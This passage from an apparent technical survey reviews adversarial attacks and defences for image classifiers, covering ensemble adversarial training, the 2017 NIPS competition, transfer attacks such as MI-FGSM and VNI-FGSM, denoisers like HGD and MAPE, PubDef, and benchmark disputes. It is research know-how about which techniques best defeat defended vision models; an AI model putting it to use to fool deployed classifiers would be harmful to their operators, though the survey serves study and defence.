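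where a minus means that the perturbation goes against the gradient on that quarter of the colour values. Any two patterns agree in two places and differ in two, so the perturbations are at right angles. Each follows the gradient on three quarters of the values and opposes it on the remaining quarter, which gives half the predicted rise in loss that FGSM achieves. In general, k perturbations rᵢ built this way each have an expected effect of

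$$\mathbb{E}[g \cdot r_i] = \frac{\varepsilon\, \|g\|_1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For k = 100, each perturbation matches the gradient's sign on 55% of the values and achieves a tenth of FGSM's predicted effect. Tramèr and colleagues prove that k orthogonal perturbations that use the full budget cannot all match the signs more closely.

They applied this search to 500 images that the models classified correctly, with budgets of 4, 10 and 16 and up to 100 directions per image. The undefended Inception v3 had more than 50 harmful directions for 30% of the images. At budgets of 10 and above, the search on the one-step-trained version found no harmful direction for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. Inc-v3ens3 had many harmful directions for only a small fraction of the images.

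The search depends on the model's gradient, so a low count can mean either that harmful perturbations are rare or that the gradient points away from them. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the one-step-trained model's empty results to gradient masking and consider Inc-v3ens3 more robust. This is plausible because Inc-v3ens3's gradient is more informative, but the count cannot prove that its images have no harmful perturbations nearby.

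### Open to white-box iterative attacks

Ensemble adversarial training does not protect a model against an attacker who has its weights and takes several gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues report that the ensemble-trained models do about as badly under such attacks as the one-step-trained Inception v3. Kannan and colleagues measured this with one-step and iterative targeted attacks of up to ten steps and a budget of 16. Under the most effective attack, the ensemble-trained Inception v3 was 1.3% accurate, no better than after ordinary one-step training.

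IncRes-v2ens looks far more robust against one-step attacks. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran white-box attacks on it using 5,000 images that it normally classified correctly. Its accuracy against FGSM was 84.4% with a perturbation budget of 2, 87.4% with 5 and 90.2% with 10. Larger perturbations should lower accuracy, so the rise suggests that the model's gradient still misleads one-step attacks.

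Two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, reduced the accuracy of IncRes-v2ens to 0.2% and 0.9% in the same study. These figures are weaker evidence against the defence than they appear, because both attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed limit on its size. Such attacks can fool almost any classifier if they are allowed large enough perturbations.

The original paper claimed robustness only to transferred attacks, arguing that white-box weaknesses matter to an attacker without the weights only if the perturbations transfer. The defence therefore depends on how well attackers can make iterative attacks transfer.

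### Saved versions of the same model

Vivek and colleagues object that ensemble adversarial training takes a lot of computation to produce varied examples, because each fixed model has to be trained. Gray-box adversarial training instead uses earlier versions of the model itself as the fixed sources. The method saves a copy each time the training loss falls by another 0.2, until the loss drops below 0.5. On CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives a loss of 4.6, that makes about 20 copies. Each batch includes FGSM examples from the current model and examples from one saved copy, and the method switches copies every quarter of a pass through the data. Later training leaves the copies unchanged, so their examples don't depend on the current weights.

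To evaluate the gray-box method, Vivek and colleagues attacked each finished model with FGSM examples from every version saved during its training and reported the lowest accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with a perturbation budget of 8, the lowest accuracy was 44.0% for one-step training, 36% to 37% for three ensemble-trained models and 65.4% for the gray-box method.

The test favours the gray-box method because the method trains on the same type of attack from the same type of source. Its accuracy rises to 67.4% when the budget doubles to 16, which may indicate gradient masking. The comparison therefore shows that the method resists FGSM examples from its own training history, but does not establish that it resists iterative attacks.

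### Iterative examples from a defended model

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* reports that iterative examples transfer well between models trained in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on one-step adversarial examples had 55.8% accuracy on I-FGSM examples from an undefended network, but only 28.5% on those from another network trained on one-step examples. Cascade adversarial training therefore computes I-FGSM examples on a model that has already had adversarial training, and mixes them with one-step examples from the new model. An optional penalty keeps the new model's internal features similar for ordinary and altered images.

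The table gives accuracies in percent for 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the lowest accuracy on I-FGSM examples transferred from seven networks, with a budget of 16.

| Training | White-box FGSM, budget 16 | White-box I-FGSM, budget 4 | Carlini–Wagner, budget 4 | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 95.2 | 9.2 | 4 | 27.9 |
| Ensemble | 72.9 | 21.1 | 6 | 54.7 |
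| Cascade | 66.7 | 33.4 | 5 | 56.4 |
| Ensemble with feature penalty | 54.5 | 38.3 | 16 | 67.7 |
| Cascade with feature penalty | 69.1 | 42.5 | 15 | 63.9 |

Cascade training clearly beats ensemble training against white-box I-FGSM, the attack it trains on, but the two perform about equally against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which neither uses in training. The feature penalty matters more than the choice of source. With the penalty, the ensemble version resists transferred attacks slightly better.

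The strongest transferred attacks in this study often came from other ensemble-trained networks. They reduced the ensemble-trained network's accuracy to about 55%, while examples from an undefended network reduced it to 77.9%. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues had found no such weakness to attacks transferred between Inc-v3ens4 and Inc-v3ens3.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) broke many published defences but could not reduce the accuracy claimed for cascade training. That accuracy was only 16% with a budget of about 4 colour steps, compared with over 70% for multi-step adversarial training.

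### Two models that train each other

In *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, Liao (2018) trains two networks at once, each on ordinary images and on adversarial examples computed on the other. If one network were frozen, the other would be undergoing ensemble adversarial training without examples computed on itself. The examples are more varied because both networks keep changing, but neither network lowers its own loss by weakening the examples it supplies, since only the other network trains on them.

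Liao tested the method on networks that classified photographs of faces into eight age groups. The attacks took a random step followed by a gradient step, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. After joint training with a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 correctly classified 52.4% of the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, up from 35.4% and close to its 56.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples made from the jointly trained networks fooled an undefended Inception v3 about as often as before, or slightly more often, so joint training had not masked the networks' gradients. White-box accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 7.2% for VGG-16 and from 8.8% to 12.6% for ResNet-50.

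## How ensemble-trained models held up and what came after them

A public competition tested ensemble adversarial training in the same year that Tramèr and colleagues proposed it. IncRes-v2ens, a model trained with this method, won the first round in August 2017 but had dropped to 56th place by the final in October.

### The 2017 competition

Google Brain's contest was part of the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference and had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs rather than images. The organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, ran every attack on the same 5,000 secret images and then ran every defence on all the results. For each batch of 100 images they drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random, told the attack what it was, and clipped any colour value that went further. A program had 500 seconds per batch, which ruled out very slow methods.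 A defence d scored its accuracy averaged over all attacks a in the set A and all N images:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[ d(a(x_k)) = y_k \right]$$

Three practice rounds came before the final deadline. In the first, IncRes-v2ens scored 95.3% and beat 69 other defences, the best of which scored 89.9%. The organisers had chosen easy photographs, and the model labelled 97.9% of them correctly without any attack, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points on average.

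Tramèr and colleagues then published the model's weights. Other teams could put their own defences in front of it, and most of the top final entries did. Attackers could also use it as a surrogate, which made their attacks on it white-box.

A Tsinghua University team won both attack tracks with MI-FGSM. Its untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight models: four undefended ones, the three ensemble-trained ones and an Inception v3 with one-step adversarial training. The first seven each had a weight of 1/7.25 and the last had 0.25/7.25, so the ensemble-trained models made up 41% of the total weight. With the usual ten steps and decay factor, the entry succeeded more than twice as often as the organisers' FGSM baseline, which had a 34.6% success rate.

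For the targeted track, the team had seen no transfer at all, so it attacked the public models that it expected defenders to use. At a budget of 4, it gave IncRes-v2ens two-thirds of the weight and Inception v3 the rest, and took 40 steps. At larger budgets, those two had 4/11 each and three adversarially trained Inception v3 models had 1/11 each, with 20 steps. The update also replaced the sign with a rounded value:

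$$x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{Clip}_{[-2,2]}\left( \operatorname{round}(g_{t+1}) \right)$$

Here g is the running sum of gradients divided by their standard deviation. A colour value doesn't change if its running sum is weak, and changes by 2α if the sum is strong. The entry's 40.2% success rate is probably weak evidence of targeted transfer, since many of the defences contained one of its surrogates.

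The table gives the final accuracy of four defences in percent. The last column, which was not used in the ranking, shows each defence's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most.

| Final rank | Defence | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HGD, a trained denoiser | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, then IncRes-v2ens | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 24 | Random perturbation, then IncRes-v2ens | 87.2 | 53.6 |
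| 56 | IncRes-v2ens alone | 77.3 | 1.9 |

A defence could have a high average accuracy and still fail badly against one attack, because the average covered so many attacks. The points awarded imply that 145 attacks counted, and many of them were weak. If one attack cuts a defence's accuracy from 96% to 12%, the average over 145 attacks falls by only 0.6 points. The success of an attack also varied between defences. Tsinghua's untargeted entry fooled one defence on 13.6% of images, while the second-placed entry fooled every defence on at least 34.1%.

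Publishing the weights probably explains most of IncRes-v2ens's fall, since iterative white-box attacks were already known to defeat models of this kind. The entries had also improved between rounds.

Rafael Moraes's entry, which placed 24th, kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every submitted attack, including those that used IncRes-v2ens itself as a surrogate, and took no longer to run than the bare model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences built on ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case than the overall winner. But the bare model did worse than any of these defences, so the random perturbation must have supplied much of the protection. Attackers didn't know about the perturbation in advance. If they had, they could have averaged gradients over many random perturbations.

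### Stronger transferred attacks

The final round mixed transferred attacks with white-box ones. Other experiments attacked an ensemble-trained model that was not among the surrogates, which is the setting the defence was built for. The table gives success rates in percent for untargeted attacks with a budget of 16. "Transformations" means random resizing, blurred gradients and darker copies combined.

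| Surrogates | Attack | Inc-v3ens3 | IncRes-v2ens | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | FGSM | 11.3 | 4.8 | Dong and colleagues |
| Inception v3 | MI-FGSM | 15.1 | 7.8 | Dong and colleagues |
| Six models, two of them ensemble-trained | MI-FGSM | 37.6 | 23.3 | Dong and colleagues |
| Inception v3 | VMI-FGSM | 32.8 | 17.5 | Wang and He |
| Inception v3 | VNI-FGSM with transformations | 78.6 | 65.3 | Wang and He |
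| Four undefended models | MI-FGSM | 39.4 | 24.2 | Wang and He |
| Four undefended models | VNI-FGSM | 71.3 | 52.9 | Wang and He |
| Four undefended models | MI-FGSM with transformations | 91.3 | 86.8 | Wang and He |
| Four undefended models | VNI-FGSM with transformations | 95.5 | 92.3 | Wang and He |

Momentum attacks built on a single surrogate model rarely fooled ensemble-trained models. Dong and colleagues had to attack six models at once to fool IncRes-v2ens on almost a quarter of the images. The two ensemble-trained models among the six may not have contributed much, since Wang and He reached nearly the same rate with four undefended surrogates. The comparison is inexact, though, because Wang and He took half as many steps and used slightly different models and other images.

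The transformations increased attack success the most. With four surrogates, they raised the success rate of MI-FGSM on IncRes-v2ens by 62.6 points. Variance tuning alone raised it by 26.5 points, but adding variance tuning to the transformations raised it by only a further 4.2.

Ensemble adversarial training still gave some protection. In Wang and He's test, plain MI-FGSM from Inception v3 fooled an undefended Inception-ResNet v2 on 42.4% of the images and the ensemble-trained IncRes-v2ens on 6.2%. With VNI-FGSM and transformations, those rates rose to 89.0% and 65.3%. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which ensemble adversarial training resisted perturbations from a trained generator on MNIST and CIFAR-10, often better than training on examples from iterative attacks did.

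#### What happened to the theorem

The theorem behind ensemble adversarial training limits how much a model's error can rise under a future attack. The limit depends mainly on the discrepancy between that attack and the training attacks. FGSM examples from the two fixed models that helped to train IncRes-v2ens, which are close to the examples it saw in training, fooled it on 4.8% and 7.5% of the images. VNI-FGSM with transformations fooled it on 92.3%. For the theorem to hold, the discrepancy and the other terms must therefore add up to about 0.85 or more, which makes the bound too loose to offer protection. VNI-FGSM with transformations was "much stronger" than the training attacks, and the theorem excludes that case.

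The attackers had not broken any rule to get there. They kept to the same budget, used undefended surrogates and never queried the victim.

In their appendix, Tramèr and colleagues explain the condition by saying that the discrepancy should be small if models rank in much the same order of robustness under the new attack as under the old ones. This proved too optimistic. IncRes-v2ens was still harder to fool than its undefended counterpart, so at least that part of the ranking held, but both models failed far more often. The formal discrepancy depends on how often two models agree, which can change a great deal while their ranking stays the same.

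#### Why smoother gradients work on these victims

IncRes-v2ens was trained to resist perturbations that follow the raw gradient of an undefended model at the original image. These gradients contain a lot of fine detail, some of it specific to one network. Averaging gradients over a wide neighbourhood, or blurring them, removes much of that detail, so the resulting perturbations are unlike those in the training data.

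The earlier example of a loss with a steady rise and a ripple roughly illustrates the effect. A single gradient had the right sign for the steady rise at 54% of points, and the mean of 20 gradients did at about 79%. Suppose the ensemble-trained victim's loss now depends only on the steady rise, and equally on every colour value. An attack with single gradients then raises the loss by 54% minus 46%, or 8%, of what a white-box attack would. Averaged gradients raise it by about 58%.

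One result from Wang and He is consistent with smoothing having a special advantage against ensemble-trained models. As they widened the neighbourhood they sampled from, success against undefended models peaked while success against ensemble-trained models was still rising. The success rates are less clear evidence. For attacks built on Inception v3, variance tuning multiplied the odds of success by just over 3 against both Inception v4 and IncRes-v2ens. The transformations multiplied the odds by about 8 against Inception v4 and 12 against IncRes-v2ens. If smoothing does have a special advantage, it therefore shows mainly in the transformations, which include TIM's blurred gradients.

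### Cleaning the image first

HGD, the "high-level representation guided denoiser" that won the defence track, leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the perturbation before classification. The Tsinghua team behind it took 20 photographs from each ImageNet class, altered them with FGSM and I-FGSM on many models and combinations of models, and trained a network D to estimate the perturbation. The defence subtracts that estimate from the incoming image:

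$$\hat{x} = x^* - D(x^*)$$

An ordinary denoiser learns to make x̂ match the original photograph pixel by pixel. HGD compares instead what a classifier makes of the two images, using the output f_l of one of its last layers:

$$L = \| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \|_1$$

The team tried comparing features at the last convolutional layer and at the logits. A third version dropped the comparison and trained the denoiser on the classifier's loss for the true label. The team found that comparing features worked better than comparing pixels. A likely reason is that small errors left in many pixels can add up inside the classifier, as a perturbation does, but barely raise a pixel-by-pixel loss.

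The runner-up randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to IncRes-v2ens. Its designers, Xie, Zhang and colleagues, hoped to disrupt the precise pattern on which a perturbation depends. NRP (neural representation purifier) trains a network to clean images, using a training signal it derives without labels. DiffPure, from 2022, uses a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into images step by step. It adds enough random noise to mask much of the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise, which takes many passes through a large network for each image.

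Wang and He tested nine defences against VNI-FGSM combined with transformations, but did not test DiffPure. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of these defences and for the two ensemble-trained models with no added defence.

| Victim | From Inception v3 | From four undefended models |
|---|---|---|
| HGD | 73.4 | 94.7 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 65.3 | 92.3 |
| IncRes-v2ens with random resizing | 64.5 | 92.4 |
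| Inc-v3ens3 | 78.6 | 95.5 |
| Inc-v3ens3 with JPEG compression | 85.0 | 97.1 |
| Inc-v3ens3 with ComDefend, a trained compressor | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Inc-v3ens3 with fewer colour levels | 57.9 | 82.3 |
| Inc-v3ens3 with NRP | 58.9 | 84.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 52.1 | 77.4 |

Random resizing added nothing to IncRes-v2ens's protection. The attack also resizes images at random while computing its gradients, so its perturbations already have to work on resized images. JPEG compression and ComDefend made the attack on Inc-v3ens3 succeed more often. Part of that increase may come from the compression itself, which removes details the classifier needs, because every wrong label counts as a successful attack. NRP and coarser colours helped, but the four-surrogate attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

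Randomised smoothing held up best. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and it can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain L2 length changes the result. But if an attack can change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255, its perturbation of a 224 by 224 image can have an L2 length of about 24, with values scaled from 0 to 1. That is far beyond what such guarantees cover on ImageNet.

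In their report on the contest, Kurakin and colleagues pointed out another weakness of cleaning defences. These defences fail when the attacker knows about them and has white-box access, because the attacker can then treat the cleaner and the classifier as one network and attack both together.

### Multi-step adversarial training at ImageNet scale

Training on iterative examples failed on ImageNet in 2016, but later groups got it to work with PGD, usually with a perturbation limit of 4 instead of 16. This approach largely avoids the gradient masking of one-step training, because it is much harder for a model to learn gradients that mislead a series of steps than gradients that mislead a single step.

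Progress since then has come mostly from larger networks and richer training. *RobustBlack*, by Djilani and colleagues, tested nine robust ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking by accuracy under the white-box attacks of AutoAttack. Under these attacks, at a budget of 4, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 classified 35.0% of images correctly. The best of the nine, a Swin-L transformer with 197 million weights, reached 59.6%. Its training added pre-training on a large dataset, heavy data augmentation, label smoothing and a running average of the weights. It still misclassified four images in ten, even though the budget was a quarter of the usual one for transferred attacks.

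Transferred attacks had little effect on any of these models. Djilani and colleagues computed the attacks on an ordinary wide ResNet and tested them on 5,000 validation images. The table gives the results in percent at a perturbation budget of 4. LGV, the last attack in the table, uses many slightly changed versions of its surrogate model.

| Victim, adversarially trained | White-box accuracy | MI-FGSM success | VNI-FGSM success | LGV success |
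|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 38.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Swin-L | 59.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

LGV fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 90.1% of the images under the same conditions. A small attack budget does not fully explain the protection. In a further test, apparently with a budget of 16, VNI-FGSM fooled the robust ResNet-50 13.2% of the time and an undefended one 96.9% of the time. Taking five times as many steps raised the success rate against the robust model only to 15.0%.

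Model size mattered less than training method. Swin-L, with 197 million weights, was more accurate under AutoAttack than a smaller Swin with 88 million, but not clearly more accurate against transferred attacks. A defence that mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one came second under AutoAttack, with 58.5% accuracy, but did worse than plain adversarially trained ResNets against many transferred attacks. Djilani and colleagues suspect the cause is its ordinary network, which resembles the surrogates that attackers normally use.

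Attacks built on robust surrogates transfer better to these victims, perhaps because robust models have similar gradients. When Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images, those of robust models were closer in direction to one another than to those of ordinary models, even across very different architectures. With robust surrogates, the best attack on Swin-L was BASES, which adjusts the weights of its surrogates by querying the victim, but its result rose only from 1.3% to 12.6%.

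Multi-step training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a robust ResNet-50 labels 63.0% of them correctly, compared with 80.4% for an undefended one. An operator who expects few attacks may not accept that loss.

### PubDef: training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues returned to training on other models' adversarial examples. They argue that an operator can keep a model's weights secret and watch for suspicious queries, but cannot stop anyone from downloading a public model and using it to craft attacks that transfer. Their defence, PubDef, addresses only these transfer attacks, and they assume that the attacker can use any public model and any known attack but cannot train or fine-tune a network.

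The attacker's options then form a finite list, since each one is a pair of a surrogate and an attack algorithm. If πᵢ is the probability of the i-th pair and xᵢ* the image it produces, the defender minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y} \left[ J_\theta(x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, J_\theta(x_i^*, y) \right]$$

PubDef's altered images do not depend on the weights θ of the model being trained, because it drops the share of examples that ensemble adversarial training drew from that model's own gradient. It also replaces the single-step attack with PGD.

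Sitawarin and colleagues first treated the problem as a game with four public surrogates. A defender who trains one specialised model for each surrogate and picks among them at random, using the best possible probabilities, has an expected accuracy of 73.0%. A single model trained against all four attacks reached between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the attack, so the defender does not need to guess which attack will be used.

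The choice of source models mattered much more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups by how they were trained: normally, adversarially under an L∞ bound, adversarially under an L2 bound, or to resist corruptions such as blur and noise. They took one model from each group, except on ImageNet, where they used only three because L2-robust models were hard to find. On CIFAR-10, leaving out either the L2-robust or the corruption-robust source lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by around 30 points. Training on 24 sources instead of four raised that accuracy by only about one point and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one point.

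These results bear on whether ensemble adversarial training helps because its adversarial examples come from separate models (decoupling) or because those models differ from one another (diversity). Tramèr and colleagues used only undefended networks as fixed sources and saw little gain from adding a third. They varied the networks' architecture, but PubDef's results suggest that varying how the networks were trained matters more.

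To evaluate PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues ran 11 attack algorithms on each of 24 public models, half of them robustly trained, and recorded accuracy under the most successful of these 264 attacks. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary images | Strongest of 264 transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 |
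| PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

The paper's summary rounds PubDef's result under attack to 62%. With either figure, PubDef loses 15 to 17 points to the strongest attack. The multi-step model loses 27, far more than Djilani and colleagues measured for a robust ResNet-50, probably because they first used only ordinary surrogates, while half of the public models here were robust.

PubDef was most vulnerable to an attack that was computed on an undefended ResNet-50 and combined NI-FGSM's look-ahead with several image transformations. Its accuracy was 70.6% under the attacks it had trained on and 7.6 points lower under attacks it had never seen. On CIFAR-10 the drop was only 1.7 points. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations have a simpler structure than their variety suggests. Their evidence is that perturbations computed on models from the same group point in similar directions,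 most of all for the two adversarially trained groups.

The training also takes less time than multi-step adversarial training. The defender can compute all the altered images in advance, which takes about as long as 16 passes of adversarial training. Each later pass takes a fifth as long as an adversarial one, so 50 passes, including the time to compute the images, take about as long as 26 passes of adversarial training.

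#### Where PubDef fails

An attacker with white-box access can reduce PubDef's accuracy to zero by running enough steps of PGD. The weights must therefore stay secret, which rules out any product that runs the model on a customer's device.

PubDef is also vulnerable to attacks that query the model. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 1,000 queries per image cut its accuracy to 8.8%. Adding a little random noise to each incoming image raised its accuracy under the attack to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of a model trained on multi-step attacks with the same noise added. The noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 88.9%.

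The assumption that attackers cannot train anything is the hardest to defend. DRA needs only one graphics processor to turn a ResNet-50 into a much better surrogate, and PubDef's tests do not show how well it would resist attacks from such a model. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker with a private surrogate might get past it. On CIFAR-10, they did test 33 attacks that each used several public models at once. The best of these left accuracy at 91.7%, higher than the 88.6% under the best single-model attack. However, these attacks simply averaged four models' logits, and the tests predate the strongest gradient methods, such as MEF.

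### MAPE: a denoiser with many teachers

In June 2026, *MAPE* ("multi-source adversarial perturbations elimination"), by Liu, Xie and colleagues, applied the same idea of using varied sources to the denoiser. Like HGD, it estimates the perturbation with a separate network and subtracts it. It trains that network on the classification loss of the cleaned image, using DIM and PGD examples from ten pre-trained models, and switches models after every small batch.

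A scheduling rule picks the next model. Liu and colleagues measure how much the output scores of two models differ with the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least total movement that turns one distribution of scores into the other. After a batch from model i, the probability of choosing model j is

$$P_j \propto \ln(W_{ij} + 1) \cdot \left( 1 - \frac{M_j}{\sum_k M_k} \right)$$

where M_j counts how often the schedule has used model j so far. The first factor favours a model unlike the last one, and the second holds back models that have already had many turns. With two candidates, the second factor is strong. If their differences favour A over B by 60 to 40 and the schedule has used them in that proportion, the next choice is even. With ten models it is weak: a model with 20% of the turns so far has a factor of 0.8, and one with 10% has a factor of 0.9.

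Liu and colleagues tested MAPE on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with images of only 64 by 64 pixels. They used a ResNet-34 classifier and a budget of 8. The table gives accuracy in percent against 50-step VNI-FGSM examples made on surrogate models that none of the defences had seen in training.

| Defence | Ordinary images | From ShuffleNet | From ResNet-V2-50 | From a vision transformer |
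|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 |
| Adversarial training | 58.4 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| HGD | 72.4 | 64.4 | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| MAPE | 74.9 | 69.9 | 72.6 | 64.3 |

Using several source models mattered more than the scheduling rule. When trained only on examples from the ResNet-34, the denoiser was about 7 points less accurate against attacks from ShuffleNet than against attacks from the ResNet-34. Choosing at random among the ten models cut that gap to 2.7 points, and the scheduling rule cut it to 1.7. The rule also raised average accuracy under attack by about two points over random choice.

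Because all ten training sources were convolutional networks, MAPE and HGD both performed worst on the vision transformer's examples (last column), even though those examples did the least harm to the undefended classifier. An obvious remedy would be to add a transformer to the training sources. The results also assume an attacker who knows neither the classifier nor the denoiser, and classifying 64 by 64 pixel photographs with 100 possible labels is much easier than classifying full ImageNet.

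## How attacks and defences are compared

MAPE's tests used smaller images and fewer classes than those of PubDef or the robust Swin-L, so nobody can rank the three from the published figures. Attacks are easier to rank, because the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs more than a hundred of them under the same conditions. The untargeted attacks use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 1,000 images, shrunk from 299 to 224 pixels a side. Besides the surrogate itself there are twelve victims:

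- three more convolutional networks: VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3
- four transformers: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin
- five defences: an adversarially trained model, HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure

Wang and colleagues rank attacks by their average success over all 13 models, including white-box success on the ResNet-50 surrogate. The table gives this average in percent, the average without the surrogate, and the number of gradients each attack usually computes per image.

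| Attack | Gradients per image | Average of 13 models | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| FGSM | 1 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| DIM | 10 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| PGN | 400 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| MEF | 200 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The 13-model average includes the surrogate, so an attack that fools its surrogate every time gets 7.7 points from that model alone. Excluding the surrogate doesn't change the ranking of the attacks, but it increases FGSM's lead over I-FGSM from 2.6 points to 7.0.

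Ten of the 21 gradient attacks listed after VMI-FGSM score lower than it does. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of unfair comparisons in earlier papers, and name AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%) as examples. But both mainly adapt the step size and momentum and compute one gradient per step, while VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step, so it would be surprising if they beat it. MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison. AI-FGTM also scores lower than MI-FGSM, but AdaMSI-FGM scores 1.6 points higher.

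Attacks that share a name can also be confused. The benchmark's "PI-FGSM" spreads any change that exceeds the budget over neighbouring pixels, and is older than the look-ahead attack of the same name.

### The dispute over DIM

DIM, which resizes and pads the image at random, predates the other input transformations, and most of its successors beat it in the benchmark. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite. Like the benchmark, it used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16, with 5,000 images. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on each study's undefended victims. The victims differ between studies, so only the order within each column can be compared.

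| Attack | Benchmark, seven victims | Zhao and colleagues, four victims |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 50.9 | 76.2 |
| TIM | 31.1 | 72.6 |
| SIM | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| Variance tuning | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| Admix | 61.1 | 62.5 |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how many altered copies of the image each attack uses per step. DIM usually uses one, while SIM, Admix and variance tuning average over several. Zhao and colleagues used five for every attack. In their tests of attacks from Inception v3 on ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies beat DIM with one copy, by 68.6% to 65.4%, but DIM with 20 copies reached 76.5%.

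Other differences in settings also help to explain the order. Zhao and colleagues tested only the core technique of each attack. They ran Admix by mixing in another photograph, without the darker copies it normally includes from SIM, and it dropped from first place to last. They also ran TIM on shifted copies of the image instead of using the blur that usually replaces them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, likewise found real shifts more effective than the blur. In the benchmark, the transformations run for ten steps with momentum, while Zhao and colleagues ran them for 50 steps without it.

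The benchmark itself provides evidence for DIM. DEM, the version of DIM that uses several copies per step, averages 68.1% over all 13 models, more than 11 points above Admix. But the claim that DIM beats its successors covers only the four successors in the table, the latest of which dates from 2021. Seven newer transformations score higher than DEM in the benchmark, and OPS beats it by 23 points. Their lead might shrink if every attack used the same number of gradients, but nobody has published that comparison for all of them.

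In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, variance tuning did slightly better than DIM against DiffPure, as did SIM and Admix against Google Cloud Vision. The Google test used only 100 images per attack, so each score has a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way, which is too large to separate attacks that scored between 61% and 67%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DIM's success to the diversity of its copies, which they measure as the average change in the surrogate's highest logit. The change is 0.23 for DIM, 0.0017 for TIM, 0.00039 for SIM, 0.00009 for variance tuning and −0.035 for Admix. These figures match the top and bottom of the attacks' ranking but not the middle, since variance tuning beat SIM on all four undefended victims despite its smaller change. An average change is also a poor measure of diversity, because increases and decreases in the logit cancel out.

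### Equal numbers of gradients

Li and colleagues' benchmark, TA-Bench, takes into account how much computation each attack uses. It used ten surrogates, from VGG-19 to recent transformers, with 100 steps and a maximum perturbation of 8. They compared variance tuning with a plain baseline that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and does the same number of backward passes. The baseline transferred better, and similar baselines also beat two other attacks, IR and TAIG. Li and colleagues conclude that averaging, rather than the mechanism each paper proposed, may account for most of the success of all three attacks. For variance tuning, this agrees with the algebra, because its correction amounts to averaging gradients over a neighbourhood of the previous step's image.

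An attacker can also make an attack much stronger without computing more gradients. Li and colleagues tried many combinations of simple changes, each with a single altered copy per step. The best one adds noise, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and looks ahead along the last gradient. It left the other nine models 35.7% accurate on average when run on a ResNet-50, compared with 87.8% for I-FGSM.

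The type of momentum hardly mattered in that combination. Averaged over the ten surrogates, victims' accuracy was 42.42% with PI-FGSM's look-ahead, 42.45% with NI-FGSM's and 42.46% with plain momentum. The look-ahead had gained many points in tests on Inception v3 alone, so the random changes to the image seem to provide nearly all of the same benefit.

A strong baseline can also reverse the ranking of other methods. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the nine victim models when ResNet-50 is the surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

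| Method added | To I-FGSM | To the combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| NAA, which disrupts important internal features | 70.3 | 38.0 |
| LGV, which collects several versions of the surrogate | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| MBA, which samples surrogates from a distribution | 63.4 | 27.1 |
| DRA, which retrains the surrogate | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate | 47.5 | 43.0 |

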